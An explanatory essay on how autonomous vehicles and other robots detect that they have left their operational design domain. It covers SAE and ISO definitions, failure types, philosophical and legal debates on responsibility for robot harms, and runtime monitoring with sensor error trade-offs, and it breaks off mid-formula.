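# A robot's duty to detect that it has exceeded its limits of safe operation

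## What does it mean for a robot to leave its limits of safe operation?

Robots that work among people, such as cars, drones, ships and surgical machines, have stated limits of safe operation. Their makers design and test them for particular weather, speeds, places and sometimes hours of the day, and regulators and buyers accept them on that basis. A robot can leave these limits when conditions change, for example when the weather worsens or a road closes. Engineers and lawyers want to know how a robot can detect that this has happened, what it should do next, and who is responsible if it carries on. When they write that a robot "must" detect something, they mean that people must design it to do so.

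Suppose a driverless delivery van is designed to drive at up to 20 metres per second (72 km/h), in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour, with visibility of at least 60 metres. A storm breaks, and within minutes the rain reaches 25 millimetres an hour and visibility drops to 40 metres. The van is now outside its limits for rain and visibility, even though nothing on it has broken.

The van's limits depend on one another. Suppose it takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet road. From 20 m/s, it travels 10 metres before the brakes act and another 50 while braking (v²/2a, or 400/8), for a total of 60 metres, which is also its visibility limit. If it could see only 40 metres ahead, it would still be travelling at nearly 13 m/s when it reached a stalled car, even if it began reacting as soon as the car came into view.

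### The operational design domain

Engineers call the van's set of conditions its operational design domain, or ODD. The usual definition comes from *J3016* (2021), a vocabulary of driving automation published by SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. *J3016* defines an ODD as the "operating conditions under which" a driving automation system or one of its features "is specifically designed to function". These may concern the weather, the place, the time of day, the traffic or the road. The April 2021 edition is still in force. The British Standards Institution's catalogue lists the version published jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as current but under review.

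The definition concerns what the makers designed the machine for, not what it can actually cope with. If the van slowed to 16 m/s, it could stop within 40 metres and might well get through the murk without trouble. It would still be outside its ODD the whole way, because its maker set a 60-metre limit regardless of speed. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that performance may drop beyond the boundary without necessarily causing a safety problem.

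An ODD exit is the moment when actual conditions stop matching the ODD, whether or not the machine detects it. SAE International makes this slightly less clear by allowing for conditions that change quickly and leaving the automated system to determine when a change calls for a response. In its example, a motorway system that needs visible lane lines handles a short faded stretch by relying on other cues, such as its map or the vehicle ahead. When the lines later disappear for longer, the system asks the human to take over. This is sensible engineering, since a van that stopped for every ten-second cloudburst would be a hazard. But it can't be the whole definition, because no system could ever miss an exit if exits counted only once the system had determined them.

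Limits differ between machines. *J3016* describes a vehicle that may drive only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, an association that writes standards for vehicle development, describes a motorway system for dry conditions only. Dario and colleagues give figures for an aircraft system that finds the runway by camera. In the table below, the figures for the drone, the ship and the surgical robot are illustrative.

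| Machine | What the limit concerns | The limit |
|---|---|---|
| Car with a motorway system (ASAM) | Road and weather | Four-lane divided motorway, dry conditions only |
| Aircraft landing by camera (Dario and colleagues) | Position, attitude, weather | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles along the approach; roll within 10° either way; clear daylight, no fog or rain |
| Drone | Wind | Steady wind up to 10 m/s, gusts up to 12 m/s |
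| Ship | Sea state | Up to sea state 4 (waves up to 2.5 m) |
| Surgical robot | Force and movement | Up to 5 newtons at the instrument tip; patient movement under 2 mm |

Some of these entries are numbers that a sensor can measure. Others, like "dry", require someone to decide how much water on the road counts as wet. For the surgical robot, the "environment" is a patient.

Developers need to do more than write the limits down. In its guidance, the University of York asks them to show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state.

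### Four ways for things to go wrong

The storm takes the van past a limit its designers wrote down. Three other kinds of problem are easy to confuse with this one.

A failed part can make a vehicle unfit to go on as before, even when rain, speed and visibility are all within limits. SAE International calls this a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving on a sustained basis. One of its examples is a radar fault that leaves a car unable to detect objects in its path reliably.

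The van can also perform badly when every part works as built. For example, after a shower, low sun glares off the wet road and the camera software misses a cyclist. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards of this sort, which arise without any fault. It calls the weakness behind them a functional insufficiency, meaning that either the specification left something out or the sensors and software do not perform well enough. A spare camera protects against a broken one, but the software company itemis points out that a second camera of the same type has the same performance limits.

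Finally, the van may meet a condition that nobody listed. For example, a flood could carry away a bridge overnight. The next afternoon, the van could approach the gap under a clear sky at 15 m/s, with every figure on its list in range. SAE International gives a less severe example, in which a driverless vehicle meets unannounced roadworks, cannot get round them and asks a remote human for a path. SAE describes those roadworks as "within its ODD". If the van's three limits are read just as literally, the missing bridge is not an ODD exit either, so the van could fulfil a duty to detect only ODD exits and still drive into the river.

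Crossing a listed limit is the only kind of departure from safe operation that a robot can detect by checking a list. The robot compares a sensor reading with a threshold its designers stored, so if the threshold is 10, a reading of 25 means it has crossed the limit. Dario and colleagues observe that monitors built on such predefined rules can be verified and certified.

When a part has failed, the comparison cannot be trusted. Engineers write self-tests for components, but those test the machine and not its surroundings, and a broken rain gauge that reports 2 millimetres an hour will make a storm look like drizzle. In the case of the missed cyclist, every comparison comes out correctly. To catch the error, the van would already need the right answer, and with that it would hardly need the camera software. Dario and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct,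 and they concede that this set is purely theoretical, because drawing its boundary would require the true answer for every possible input. In the case of the missing bridge, no comparison is possible because there is no threshold.

A listed limit is useful only if the robot can measure whether it has been exceeded. For example, the runway system's ODD requires clear daylight and no fog, but the images that Dario and colleagues used came with data on the aircraft's position and attitude and none on the weather, so their ODD check covered only the geometry. When they added artificial fog to the test images, the position data stayed the same, and the check could not detect the fog.

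A learned model can receive an out-of-distribution input, meaning sensor data unlike its training data, even when every condition is inside the ODD. The training set may have a gap, for example if the ODD allows light snow but the developers collected few pictures of it. Or the scene may be one that nobody imagined, like the bridge. An unusual input does not reliably lead to an error, since a model may handle an odd image correctly and get an ordinary one wrong. Developers also have to make the training data match the ODD. Of the 12,212 training images available for the runway system, only about 64% lay within the approach limits in the table, and the researchers discarded the rest.

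Fraunhofer's *Operational Design Domain*, an explainer from the German research organisation, states that a predefined response can safely handle an ODD exit "when reliably detected". Most of the difficulty is in detecting the exit reliably, and an ODD exit covers only changes in operating conditions, such as a storm.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 covers what developers do about the same problem before the vehicle is on the road. It sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether the vehicle behaves safely in them, which gives four areas: known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe. According to the engineering-software company Ansys, the aim is to shrink the unknown unsafe area, mainly by discovering hazardous scenarios. Developers can then treat the known hazards by changing the design or restricting the vehicle's use.

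The storm is a known scenario because the designers anticipated heavy rain and wrote a limit for it. The scenario is unsafe if the van drives on at 20 m/s with 40 metres of visibility, and safe if the van detects the rain and stops somewhere sensible. The written limit therefore makes the storm safe only if the detection works.

Black ice is harder to classify than the storm. Any competent team knows about it, so it belongs among the known unsafe scenarios, but the van's list covers only speed, rain and visibility, and ice can form on a dry, clear night. If the tyres can manage only 1 m/s² of braking, the stopping distance from 20 m/s grows from 60 metres to 210, even though all three listed conditions are within their limits. ISO calls this an insufficiency of specification. The team could fix it by adding a fourth limit, such as one on road temperature, and the van could then check for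 icy conditions against its list, as it does for the storm. A team that had never considered ice would have to count it as unknown, even if every driver in the region knew about it, because the areas are defined by what a particular team has identified.

The washed-out bridge is an unknown, unsafe scenario, at least until somebody at the company thinks of it. There are also unknown safe scenarios, such as a street covered in carnival confetti that the van crosses without trouble, but usually nobody remarks on them.

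Developers cannot list the scenarios in the unknown unsafe area, because any scenario they could list would already be known. ISO therefore has them evaluate the residual risk from such scenarios, and allows them to set a target from traffic statistics, such as one accident per given number of kilometres. The 2022 edition also added a clause on the period after release, when incidents in the field reveal some of what the developers missed. These measures give grounds for believing that the unknown unsafe area is small, but do not show that it is empty.

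This scheme does not cover the broken radar, because the standard leaves faults in electrical and electronic systems to another series, ISO 26262. A company that followed only one of the two would miss the hazards that the other covers.

### Who is meant to be watching

In a car with driver assistance, the human driver ought to detect the trouble, rather than the machine as in the cases so far. Driver assistance steers, brakes, or does both, while the driver must supervise throughout. It covers Levels 1 and 2 of SAE International's six-level scheme, which starts at Level 0 for no automation. An automated driving system (ADS) covers Levels 3 to 5 and does the whole driving task within its operational design domain (ODD), without a human watching the road.

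Driver assistance features also have an ODD. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, may be meant for motorways in fair weather. If fog forms, the driver has to notice it and respond. Under the scheme, a temporary lapse by such a feature does not count as a system failure if it results from the feature's inherent design limits, because the driver is there to deal with it. Drivers keep this role even if they stop paying attention, because the role depends on the design of the feature that is switched on.

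At Level 3, the ADS monitors the road and its own performance, and a person must be ready to respond to a takeover request, which is a warning to resume control within a certain time. The person must be receptive but doesn't have to monitor the driving. The standard compares this to a fire alarm, which people notice when it rings even if they haven't been watching it. The person should also respond to a burst tyre that drags the car sideways, even without a request. At Level 4, the ADS must be able to bring the vehicle to safety without human help. The delivery van is a Level 4 vehicle with nobody on board, so anything its designers gave it no means of detecting will probably go undetected.

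Car buyers do not reliably know what their car leaves to the driver. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi et al., 2026) cites a 2021 study in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, although no Level 3 car had yet reached the European market. It also cites evidence that drivers feel less responsible for driving safely when a system's name contains "auto" rather than "assist". A driver who believes a car is self-driving may expect it to deal with fog, even if it was designed to leave that to the driver.

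Detection should lead to fallback, which is what the machine or a human does when the system can no longer operate normally because of a failure or an ODD exit. SAE International treats fallback as a separate function from driving, so a system that drives well inside its ODD may still be unable to perform it.

A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that fallback is meant to reach when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the circumstances, the right choice may be a stop in the lane, a stop on the hard shoulder or a return to the depot.

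An ADS may operate outside its ODD for a time while it performs fallback, and the van in the storm has to. Even if it brakes as hard as it can on the wet road, it travels 60 metres outside its ODD before it stops, and each second of delay in detecting the storm adds another 20 metres.

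## Can a robot have a duty, or only the people behind it?

Suppose the delivery van never detects the storm, drives on at 20 m/s and hits a stalled car. People will say the van should have stopped, and they could mean three different things.

People who say a robot has this duty might mean a design requirement. For example, the specification for a driverless van could require it to detect rain above 10 millimetres an hour within five seconds and then begin fallback. Engineers can test that with a sprinkler and a stopwatch. On this reading, a van that fails the test is faulty but has not behaved badly, just like a kettle that doesn't switch itself off.

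They might mean that somebody broke a legal duty. Such a duty binds a person or a company, and a court or regulator can enforce it with damages, fines or a ban. Here it might bind the van's maker, the company running the fleet, or both.

Or they might mean a moral obligation, like the one a human driver has to slow down in fog. She can understand that there may be people ahead and why it matters not to hit them, so it is fair to blame her if she doesn't slow down. The van stores a rain threshold but doesn't understand what the threshold is for.

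A company can meet one of these standards and fall short of another. If the specification allows the van five minutes to detect the storm, the van can pass every test while its maker breaks a legal duty to take reasonable care. If a rain sensor stops working between two proper inspections, the van fails its requirement, but perhaps nobody has broken a duty. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) point out in *Mind the Gaps* that a person can be morally responsible without being legally responsible, and vice versa.

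### Should the law treat robots as responsible?

Lawmakers could give a robot legal duties without assuming that it understands anything. They have done this for companies, which have no conscience of their own but can own property, sign contracts and pay damages. Whether robots should have legal duties is therefore partly a question of policy.

A set of rules for robotics written in the UK in 2010 includes the statement "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents". People from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences wrote the rules at a retreat held by two public research funders, one of them the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) later republished them in *Principles of robotics*. The group was reacting to science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws, which tell robots not to harm people, to obey them and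 to protect themselves, in that order of priority. Boden and colleagues object that a robot can't know all the ways in which a person might come to harm. They also think Asimov's laws address the wrong party, because a real law has to bind the people who design and use the machine.

They say users share responsibility with the designer. Users can make a robot do things its designers never foresaw, and a parent who buys a robot for a child may have to supervise the play. Since it may be hard to work out who is responsible, they suggest a public register like the UK's for cars, or a searchable licence that names the maker and the person who acquired the robot.

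Bryson (2017), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, defends the rules as, in part, design specifications for robots that can enter British society as legal products. On that reading, they are partly a decision about which robots companies may sell. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, argues more cautiously that replacing human agency with robots may change how people attribute responsibility, and that existing law and ethics may need to develop in response.

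Boden and colleagues also claim more than they have shown when they write that if a robot's actions break the law, one or more human beings will always be responsible, legally and morally. The van can't be to blame, but that doesn't prove that somebody else is. For example, a falling branch can kill a passer-by without anyone being at fault.

The European Parliament reasoned in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) that existing liability rules work when the harm traces back to a particular human who could have foreseen and avoided it, but may fail when a robot makes autonomous decisions. It asked the European Commission to study six options, most of which concerned insurance, compensation funds and registration. The last was to create, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. Parliament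 insisted that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human, and it suggested that the more a robot can learn, the more responsibility its trainer should bear.

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter against electronic personhood in 2018. *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) gives the number of signatories as more than 150 that April, and RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018) gives it as 257 by June. In the translation published in UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, the signatories reject the claim that damage by self-learning robots could not be attributed to anyone, and they think Parliament overestimated what robots can do. They also reject three models for the new status. They object that modelling robots on human beings would give robots human rights,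 such as rights to dignity and pay. They reject the company model because a company needs people to represent and direct it, and the trust model because a trust needs a human trustee.

The argument from human rights is weak, because a legislature could create a status with a duty to pay and no right to wages. The point about companies is harder to answer. A fine changes a company's behaviour because people inside it notice the cost and decide to act differently. Now suppose the van is an electronic person with £100,000 in its account. After the crash, the injured driver receives compensation from that account. If the maker owes the account only a fixed contribution, fitting a £200 visibility sensor saves the maker nothing. Lawmakers could charge more for vans without the sensor, but they would still be regulating the maker. The signatories seem to have had a similar worry. MIT Technology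 Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018) reports their view that personhood would let manufacturers escape responsibility.

The RENFORCE post, whose author signed the letter, questions Parliament's definition of autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out independently of external control or influence. Even a simple computer simulation such as the Game of Life "takes decisions" if the phrase is read loosely enough, and no robot is strictly free of external influence, since somebody built it.

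The prevailing view is still that humans are responsible. In a paper for a robot ethics conference, Zevenbergen (2018) calls legal personhood for AI premature but allows that future conditions might justify it. The European Parliament, in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), called instead for rules on claims against the operators of AI systems.

### Asimov's laws rewritten for people

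Murphy and Woods (2009), in *Beyond Asimov*, rewrite Asimov's three laws of robotics to state the duties of the people behind a robot. They contrast functional morality, which assumes that a robot has enough agency and understanding to make moral decisions, with operational morality, which connects the robot's actions to the decisions, assumptions and investments of the people who build, commission and run it.

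Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Murphy and Woods reply that robots don't reliably recognise people or interpret scenes, and "can't tell if their world model is the world they're really in". A van that hasn't detected that it has left its ODD is in this position, because its software may still be planning for a clear, dry road. Under their replacement law, a human may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.

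This requires ordinary measures, including a safety plan, checklists, a recorder, and built-in responses such as returning home when the radio signal drops. They complained in 2009 that such responses were not yet standard. They also describe a research culture in which people preferred asking for forgiveness to asking for permission. In 1995, a Carnegie Mellon team tried to have a car drive itself from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles without getting all the permits, and had to stop in Kansas.

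Their most important claim about unforeseen conditions is that designers remain responsible even when an accident was unpredictable. A particular disturbance may be impossible to predict, but some disturbance is virtually certain. The van's designers could have known that the road ahead would one day not match the map, even though they could not have known which bridge would wash away or when.

Asimov's second law requires a robot to obey people. Murphy and Woods change this to "A robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles". The van should turn back if a police officer waves it away from a flooded street, but it should ignore an order from a hacker. Although the subject of the sentence is a robot, the designers have to decide who has authority over the van, how it will recognise those people, and what it will do when it can't tell.

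The third law requires a robot to protect its own existence. Murphy and Woods keep part of this requirement: they want a robot to have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that this allows a smooth transfer of control to others. They note that engineers have known since the 1960s how to build "guarded motion", in which a person drives and the software blocks dangerous moves unless the person explicitly orders them. Makers often leave it out because the extra sensors cost money and customers underestimate how often trouble arises. Without guarded motion, a robot depends for its protection on a remote operator who may be tired or overloaded and who sees events after a delay. Murphy and Woods compare this to an astronaut having to ask mission control for permission to duck.

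A smooth transfer of control takes preparation. Designers first have to identify which situations call for one, such as fog closing in. The robot has to detect the situation early enough, because a van at 20 m/s covers 200 metres in the ten seconds that a remote operator might need to understand the scene. Somebody has to be available to take over, with the right information and the authority to act. Sometimes control should pass from the human to the machine instead, or not pass at all. Aircraft software, for example, may refuse a pilot's command that would take the plane outside safe flight when there is too little time for a human to react. Murphy and Woods say that designers who ignore the research on failed transfers violate an ethical obligation.

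Some of Murphy and Woods's technical complaints are out of date, since machines now follow spoken instructions far better than they did in 2009. Their argument about responsibility doesn't depend on those complaints, and they expect the links of accountability to matter however autonomous robots become. A harder problem is that "highest standards" is vague. As a rough test, they suggest that developers imagine what a panel of experts from the engineering body IEEE would write about the robot after an accident.

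### The moral argument for self-monitoring

The moral case for making a robot monitor its own limits is that the company deploying it imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. A company that puts a driverless van on the road, for example, knows that the van will meet surprises, even if it can't say which. If the van hurts somebody because it failed to detect one, the company can't plead ignorance that it could have avoided. So the company should take reasonable steps to make the van detect trouble, or keep it away from places where it can't do so.

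Every driver imposes risks on strangers without asking their permission, so the cyclist's lack of consent doesn't by itself make it wrong to operate the van, but it does raise the standard of care. Because the company earns the revenue while the cyclist bears some of the danger, the cyclist can fairly expect sensible precautions. A company that removes the human driver also removes the driver's eyesight and common sense, and it seems reasonable to ask for something in their place.

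The claim about avoidable ignorance needs more support. In "Culpable Ignorance" (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith describes a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. He didn't know about the danger, but he would have if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. Smith calls his failure to read it a "benighting act", because it kept him ignorant, and she distinguishes it from the unwitting wrongful act that followed, which was giving the oxygen.

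With robots, years can pass between a benighting act, which leaves people ignorant of a danger, and the dangerous event itself. Suppose a manager drops the visibility sensor from the van's design in March to save £200, and in November of the following year a van drives into fog at full speed. Nobody at the company is doing anything wrong at that moment, because nobody knows about the fog. If anyone is to blame, it is for the decision in March. Smith's benighting acts include failing to investigate, as when a company never tests in fog, and preventing a later discovery, as when it leaves out the sensor that would have revealed the fog.

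Smith asks whether the doctor is to blame only for not reading the journal or also for the blindness. Suppose a second company also leaves out the sensor, but its vans never meet fog. If people deserve blame only for the benighting act, the earlier failure that left them ignorant, then both companies are equally to blame, although only one has injured anybody. Philosophers disagree about whether blame is limited in this way. The answer makes little difference to a duty to monitor, because both companies had already failed in that duty in March.

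Gideon Rosen doubts that anyone can be confident about such blame. "Skepticism about Moral Responsibility" (2004) argues that someone who acts wrongly out of ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for the ignorance, which requires an earlier blameworthy act. But she may have done that act in ignorance too. Perhaps the manager left out the sensor because he had read in a report that fog was rare in the district, and the report's writer had used bad weather data because she believed a colleague had checked it. According to Rosen, someone in the chain is to blame only if one of them did something while knowing that, all things considered, they ought not to do it. Such knowing wrongdoing is hard to tell apart from a moment of self-deception or a change of mind, so he concludes that we should rarely be confident in blaming anyone.

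Rosen's argument casts much more doubt on blame than on duty. He accepts that people have obligations to inform themselves, such as keeping their eyes on the road while driving. The manager could fail in an obligation of that kind even if Rosen is right that nobody can confidently blame him for it. William FitzPatrick, in a 2008 reply to this kind of scepticism, denies that blame requires knowing wrongdoing. He argues that people can be to blame for ignorance that they could reasonably have been expected to remedy, if they failed to do so through vices such as overconfidence or laziness. That seems closer to how engineering failures happen, because people rarely decide to build a dangerous van but often assume that someone else will probably deal with the fog.

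Companies also leave better evidence of what they knew than private individuals do. If the test team warned about fog in writing and the manager shipped the van anyway, it is much easier to tell whether he knew about the risk.

### A surprise that nobody could have detected

Suppose a burst water main hollows out the ground beneath a street overnight but leaves the surface looking intact. The van drives onto it at a modest speed, the road collapses, and the van falls onto a worker in the hole. No camera, radar or weather feed could have revealed the danger.

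The argument from avoidable ignorance doesn't apply here, because a duty to detect something makes sense only if somebody could have detected it. The company knew that surprises would come, but knowing this didn't give it any way to detect the hollow road.

However, the meaning of "could" matters here. A sensor that checks for a solid surface ahead might detect a missing bridge even if no designer had ever thought about bridges. A hollow road is different, although ground-penetrating radar might have found the cavity. If the radar cost £50,000 per van, most people would probably not think the company careless for leaving it out, but they might if it cost £50. Some ignorance is easier and cheaper to avoid than other ignorance, and courts have their own tests of what a company should have foreseen.

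The company's general knowledge still gives it duties other than detection. It can keep the vans light and slow, start with a few streets, carry insurance and have an emergency plan, all of which help with dangers that no sensor reveals. If the remaining risk is too high, the company shouldn't deploy the vans. After the first collapse, the company also knows about hollow roads, so it will find it harder to claim that a second collapse was unexpected.

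### The responsibility gap

The hollow road might seem like bad luck that could happen to any driver. Some philosophers think learning machines create a more troubling kind of case, in which a machine appears to do something wrong and nobody is responsible.

Traditionally, the person who operates a machine is responsible for what it does, unless the maker supplied a faulty one. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that this rule fails for machines that learn, because nobody has enough control over their actions to be fairly held responsible for them. He introduced the term "responsibility gap" for this problem.

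Burton and colleagues explain the gap with two conditions that go back to Aristotle. A person is morally responsible for an action only if they have relevant control over it and know enough about it and its likely consequences. They add that negligent ignorance is no excuse. A learning system can make both conditions harder to meet. In one of their examples, camera software rates an object as 83% likely to be a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it rates the object as 26% likely to be a human and 67% likely to be a road sign. An engineer who can't predict or explain that change has less control over the car and knows less about what it will do next.

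The problem begins before the van is on the road, with the semantic gap between what its makers intend and what they manage to specify. They intend the van never to drive too fast to stop safely, but the limits they write down for speed, rain and visibility don't account for black ice. There is also a liability gap, in which the injured person bears the loss because the law makes nobody pay.

As a partial remedy, Burton and colleagues propose that engineers, lawyers and people who know the local roads work through borderline cases during design, such as whether a car may cross a solid line to avoid an obstacle. The team compares its judgements about these cases with its wider principles and revises either until they are consistent. This gives the makers more knowledge and control. The method helps with cases that someone on the team thinks of or a simulation generates, and Burton and colleagues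 acknowledge that it does not settle who is responsible for what happens after the design is finished.

In "Killer Robots" (2007), Robert Sparrow argues that it would be wrong to use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires someone whom others can fairly hold responsible for the deaths. He imagines such a weapon deliberately bombing soldiers who have clearly signalled that they are surrendering. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. The commander sent the weapon out but didn't choose the target. Punishing the machine would make no sense because it can't suffer.

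Sparrow's point about warnings applies to stated limits. If a maker discloses that a drone can't fly safely in wind above 10 m/s, and an operator launches it in a gale, much of the responsibility moves to the operator. A warning that the drone may fail in unforeseen conditions shifts much less responsibility, because it gives the operator nothing to act on. His conclusion is harder to apply to delivery vans, since people accept that some road accidents are nobody's fault.

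### Meaningful human control

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to say what would keep humans responsible for an autonomous system. Their answer, meaningful human control, has two conditions, which they adapted from philosophical work on free will. It doesn't require a person to steer the system.

One condition, called tracking, is that the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The van's designers have a strong reason not to hit anyone, so if the van carries on at 20 m/s when the storm has cut visibility to 40 metres, it isn't tracking. This is still true if a supervisor in a control room has a stop button but no information about the weather. A runtime monitor that detects the poor visibility and slows the van would help to restore tracking, so this account gives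 a fairly direct reason for self-monitoring.

The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A company can fail to meet this condition even if its van works very well. If the engineers who understood the rain monitor have left and the fleet manager wrongly thinks it also detects ice, there may be nobody who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it.

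One of these conditions can be met when the other is not. A chief engineer may know that the van can't detect fog and release it anyway. Tracing then succeeds, because she understood the danger, but tracking fails. In the hollow street, tracking fails because no sensor could detect the cavity. Tracing may lead to an engineer who knew that the van couldn't detect cavities, but it would be harsh to blame her for releasing it, since no human driver could detect them either.

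### Can people close the gap in advance?

Other philosophers think the responsibility gap is an illusion. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that the technology doesn't make a gap inevitable, because people decide how to design machines and how to arrange responsibility for them. Even if a company can't predict or control what its van does on a given afternoon, it has full control over whether to release the van. Daniel Tigard, in "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap", adds that people hold one another responsible in several ways, including by demanding an explanation, and that many of these remain possible when a machine is involved.

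This reply works well against a company that released the van carelessly. It works less well if the company tested thoroughly, fitted good monitors, kept the van within its limits and still caused a death. Taking a reasonable risk is different from doing wrong, and it would be odd to call the decision blameworthy only because it turned out badly.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for what an autonomous weapon does, even without any other causal link to its actions. The register that Boden and colleagues suggested is a more modest version, since it gives an injured person a place to start looking for who is responsible. But signing doesn't give anyone knowledge or control that they lacked. A safety officer who signs for the whole fleet but has no power to take it out of service mainly gives the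 company someone to blame.

Whether assigning roles closes the responsibility gap depends on the kind of gap. *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) discusses four kinds identified by Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci. A culpability gap leaves nobody to blame. Gaps in moral and public accountability leave nobody able to explain what happened, whether to the people affected or to the public. An active responsibility gap exists when the people involved don't know what they should do to prevent harm, or can't do it.

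Assigning roles helps most with the last of these. Before the van is released, the company can make one engineer responsible for the visibility limit, another for checking reports of unexpected conditions, and a fleet manager for grounding the vans when those reports look bad, provided each has the time and authority to do it. After the road collapses, these people can keep the other vans off streets with old water mains. They can also explain to the worker's family what the van could and couldn't detect, though the family may still find nobody to blame.

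## How does a machine check conditions against limits written in advance?

Suppose the van has a visibility limit of 60 metres. It needs software, called a runtime monitor, to check this and its other limits as it drives. The monitor measures each listed condition or infers it from other information, allows for error, and compares the result with the limit. It also estimates whether the van will cross a limit in the next few minutes. If conditions do cross a limit, the monitor declares an ODD exit and triggers fallback.

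### Writing a limit that software can check

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), an international standard known as ISO 34503, sets out how to write an operational design domain (ODD). It sorts conditions into scenery (roads, junctions and other fixed things), environmental conditions (weather, light and radio connection) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). Whoever writes the ODD has to give an objective measurement for each condition, such as rainfall in millimetres an hour rather than "bad weather".

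A maker that lists a broad attribute as permitted also permits all its subdivisions. Listing "rain" without a limit permits cloudbursts too, so a system that can handle only light rain needs a stated maximum, which is 2.5 millimetres an hour in ISO's example. Likewise, an ODD that includes a town centre includes any ford there unless the maker excludes it.

The measurement also needs a defined period and place. Suppose it rains at 60 millimetres an hour for ten minutes and then stops. The total for the hour is 10 millimetres, which equals the van's limit, although the rain was six times as heavy for those ten minutes. BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, a guide to applying the ISO standard, gives detailed examples of how to describe wind and rainfall in space and time. The 2025 edition is free from BSI.

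Some limits depend on others. ISO describes a system that may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. If it is doing 60 when rain starts, it is immediately over its limit, and slowing gently to 40 at 2 m/s² takes nearly three seconds. A maker can allow for this by adding a time to the limit, as in ISO's example of up to two minutes of heavy rain. The monitor then needs a clock, and the engineer has to decide whether a brief lull resets the clock. If it does, the vehicle could drive through an hour of heavy bursts without reaching two minutes.

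ISO expects the system to compare current conditions with its operational design domain (ODD) in near real time, but its standard does not cover monitoring requirements. The maker therefore has to decide how often and how accurately to measure conditions such as rain.

### Measuring the weather from a moving vehicle

The van gets its road type from satellite positioning and a map, and its speed from its wheels. Weather is harder to measure, even for instruments that stay in one place. Some rain gauges detect drops by light, impact or radar instead of collecting water. CEN's *Calibration and accuracy of non-catching precipitation measurement instruments* (2023), a report from the European standards body, lists wind, varying drop shapes and drops that cross the sensor together as sources of error. It also notes that there are no standard calibration procedures and that many manufacturers use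 their own. BSI's *BS EN 18097:2025 Hydrometry* (2025) now covers requirements and test methods for these gauges.

A van's own movement also affects the reading from its rain gauge. Suppose raindrops fall at 7 m/s and the van drives at 20 m/s. An upright sensor facing forwards is hit by nearly three times as much water (20/7) as a flat sensor on a parked van. Unless the software corrects for speed, rain of 5 millimetres an hour will read as about 14, and the van will stop in weather that its ODD allows.

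Fog interferes with the sensors that might detect it. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and its software usually looks for peaks in the returning light. *Fog-FWL* (2026), which presents a dataset of complete lidar signals, finds that this method discards most of the returns from objects in dense fog. So if the lidar detects nothing ahead, the road may be empty or the fog may be thick. The dataset should help researchers recover the hidden objects, but it does not yet include results on how well this works.

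A machine can also infer the conditions from camera images. *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (2026) cites earlier work on estimating visibility in fog with deep learning and on recognising the state of the road surface with a camera on the vehicle.

A single accuracy figure would not show whether such a detector is good enough. Suppose a truck drives for 1,000 hours in a winter, 10 of them in heavy snow. A detector that never reports heavy snow is right 99% of the time. The engineer needs separate rates for missed detections, when conditions have crossed a limit but the detector gives no warning, and false alarms, when it gives a warning but they haven't. Both rates depend on the sensor, where it is mounted and how dirty it gets, so rates measured with a clean camera on a test bench may not hold for a truck on a winter road.

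### Allowing for error

Suppose the van's visibility sensor has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 metres, so about two thirds of its readings fall within 5 metres of the truth. When the true visibility is 55 metres, a monitor that declares an exit when the reading is below 60 will miss the exit on about 16% of readings. Raising the threshold to 70 reduces this to about 0.1%. But when the true visibility is 65 metres, which the ODD allows, the higher threshold produces a false alarm on 84% of readings, compared with 16% at the lower threshold.

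Moving the threshold makes one error less likely and the other more likely, while a better sensor reduces both. Averaging helps too, and if the errors in the readings are independent, the average of four has half the standard deviation of one. But at one reading a second, the van travels 60 metres between the first reading and the fourth, and averaging can't correct for mud on the lens that makes every reading 10 metres too high.

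The right threshold depends on the consequences of each error. A missed detection can lead to a crash. A false alarm usually causes a delay, but a van that stops for no reason on a fast road is also a hazard. Suppose the engineer settles on 70 metres.

### The visibility limit and the ice

The 60-metre limit is the van's stopping distance from 20 m/s, which comes from this formula:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

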